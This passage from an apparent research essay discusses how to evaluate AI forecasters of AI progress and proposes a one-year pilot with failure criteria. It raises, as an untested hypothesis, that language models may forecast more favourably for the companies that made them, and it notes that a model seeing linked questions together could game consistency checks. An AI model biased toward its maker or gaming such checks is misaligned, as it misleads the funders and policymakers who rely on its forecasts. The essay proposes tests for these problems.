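| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistency checks can expose bad forecasts about 2035, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is good. In the last row, forecasts became less accurate as they became perfectly consistent. A forecaster who gives every AI breakthrough a 1% chance, and correctly works out all the other numbers from there, would pass any consistency check.

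Yuan and colleagues did not test conditional forecasts, so their method wouldn't have caught the contradiction between A and B. They also scored accuracy only on questions that had already resolved. No one will know whether removing contradictions improves ten-year forecasts until those forecasts resolve.

### Private evidence and conflicts of interest

METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 relied largely on evidence that isn't public, so an AI forecaster that searches the web can't find that evidence, however well it reasons.

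One remedy would be a small panel of specialists that sees confidential evidence and publishes only probabilities. If other specialists answered the same questions from public evidence, the difference in scores would show how much the confidential evidence helped. Companies could also agree to release certain internal figures a year late, so that researchers could resolve questions about them. Both ideas are inferences from what is missing, and both depend on companies agreeing.

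AI companies also make the language models inside most AI forecasters, so a combined programme would use the companies' products to assess their prospects, their rivals' prospects and the case for regulating them all. No study seems to have shown that a model's forecasts are biased towards its maker. The concern is an inference from the companies' incentives and their control over training.

Researchers could easily test whether AI models favour their makers when forecasting AI progress. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic a 60% chance and OpenAI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone within a year, while OpenAI's model gives Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 60%. Each model is ten percentage points more optimistic about its maker than the other model is. If this pattern held over many questions, at least one of the models would be biased, and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes would help to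 show which. Researchers could also swap the companies' names in the background material and see whether the forecasts changed.

Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with fewer conflicts of interest should publish independent tests of such tools, which would cost less than building rival ones. It also proposes training language models only on text from before a chosen past date, so that researchers could backtest forecasting methods on later events without the outcomes leaking into the training data.

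People and AI forecasters also have to work independently for a fair comparison. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can copy human forecasts found through search or remembered from training, and proposes measuring how much the model improves on those forecasts. For new questions about AI, it is simpler to keep the human forecasts secret until the AI forecasters have answered.

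### Which decisions could a forecast change?

A forecast changes a decision only when it crosses the point at which the decision maker would act differently. Suppose a company can delay a model for extra security work at a cost of $10 million, and the delay would prevent an accident costing $200 million. The delay is worth it if the chance of the accident is above

10/200 = 5%

A programme should identify the decision and the probability at which it would change before choosing its questions. The company should delay whether the chance is 8% or 30%, so learning which is right would not affect its decision, but learning that the chance is 6% rather than 3% would.

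Several decisions about AI have thresholds of this sort, even if nobody has written them down. These decisions include which safeguards a model needs before release, when a government should require outside testing, and whether a charity should pay for quick projects or slow ones.

A combined research programme would need to test whether forecasts are useful to decision makers, because sending them forecasts does not show this. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a contest that produced five forecasts and 29 pieces of policy advice. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the entries, and the organisers planned to show the best to decision makers. In a stricter test, each decision maker would record a provisional decision, and the probability that would reverse it, before seeing any forecast. Researchers could then provide forecasts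 for a randomly chosen group of decisions and compare how often decisions changed with and without them. More changes in the group with forecasts would show that the forecasts influenced decisions, though it would take longer to learn whether the new decisions were better.

### A one-year pilot

A pilot could test most of these requirements together. The design that follows is an illustration, and so are all its numbers.

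Three teams of ten would compete. The first would be AI forecasters, chosen for their scores on earlier questions and built on models from at least four companies. The second would be generalists with strong records, such as Metaculus' Pro forecasters, and the third would be specialists in AI who don't work for the companies in the questions. Each team's forecast would be the median of its members' forecasts, and no team would see another's until a round closed. A fourth competitor would be a mechanical rule that continues the recent trend and bases its probabilities on its past errors. If a company agreed, five more specialists would answer some of the questions with access to its confidential evidence.

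Every quarter, the teams would answer 60 yes-or-no questions about AI and 25 about other subjects, all resolving within the year. The total of 85 is slightly fewer than the 99 questions the Pro forecasters answered in FutureEval's spring season. Half of the AI questions would be about capabilities, and the rest about revenue, adoption, jobs and laws. The organisers would mark which answer to each question meant faster progress, so that they could report whether a team's forecasts were too low or too high on average, as well as how accurate they were.

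The most important comparison is between the AI forecasters and the specialists on questions about AI. A funder who wants such a forecast today would ask specialists, who are slow and expensive, so AI forecasters would be useful even if they only matched them. Todd found that specialists had underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters had, so specialists are the harder standard to meet. The questions on other subjects are a control. If the AI forecasters kept up with the generalists on those questions but fell well behind the specialists on AI, the problem would be specific to AI as a subject. If they did badly on both, the organisers would have picked weak AI forecasters.

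The pilot would use the Brier score as its main measure. If the 240 AI questions formed 24 related groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the pilot could reliably detect a difference of about 0.07. That would be enough to reveal a serious failure but not to rank teams with close scores. A team could also win just by guessing the year's pace of progress correctly, so the organisers should repeat the pilot before trusting a narrow win.

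The other parts would test skills that ordinary questions miss. For conditional questions, forecasters would give the chance of B both if A happens and if it doesn't, so that one of the two forecasts could always be scored. Each AI forecaster would answer the three parts of each consistency check in separate runs, because a model that saw all three together could multiply two of its answers to get the third.

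| Part of the pilot | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| 240 yes-or-no questions about AI | The AI forecasters score worse than the trend rule, or at least 0.07 worse than the specialists |
| Ranges for 40 quantities, such as revenue and time horizons | More than half of the outcomes are above the AI forecasters' 75th percentile |
| 60 conditional questions | Knowing whether A happened makes the forecasts of B no more accurate |
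| All trials of AI's effects that report during the year | The AI forecasters do no better than predicting the average effect of earlier trials |
| 30 consistency checks on events after 2030 | The average gap between P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B given A) is above five percentage points |
| Questions about the makers of the models | Models are on average more than five points more optimistic about their makers than other models are |
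| 20 real decisions, half of them with forecasts | Decisions with forecasts change no more often than those without |

Some of these failures would be more serious than others. Builders could probably fix contradictions with a method like Yuan and colleagues' and offset favouritism by mixing models from different companies. If the AI forecasters failed on the conditional questions, they could not be used to advise on policy, but their plain forecasts of AI progress could still be useful. If they did worse than the trend rule, funders would do better to use the rule, which costs almost nothing. If the forecasts were accurate but changed no decisions, a second year should be spent finding people who would use them before anyone paid for more accuracy.
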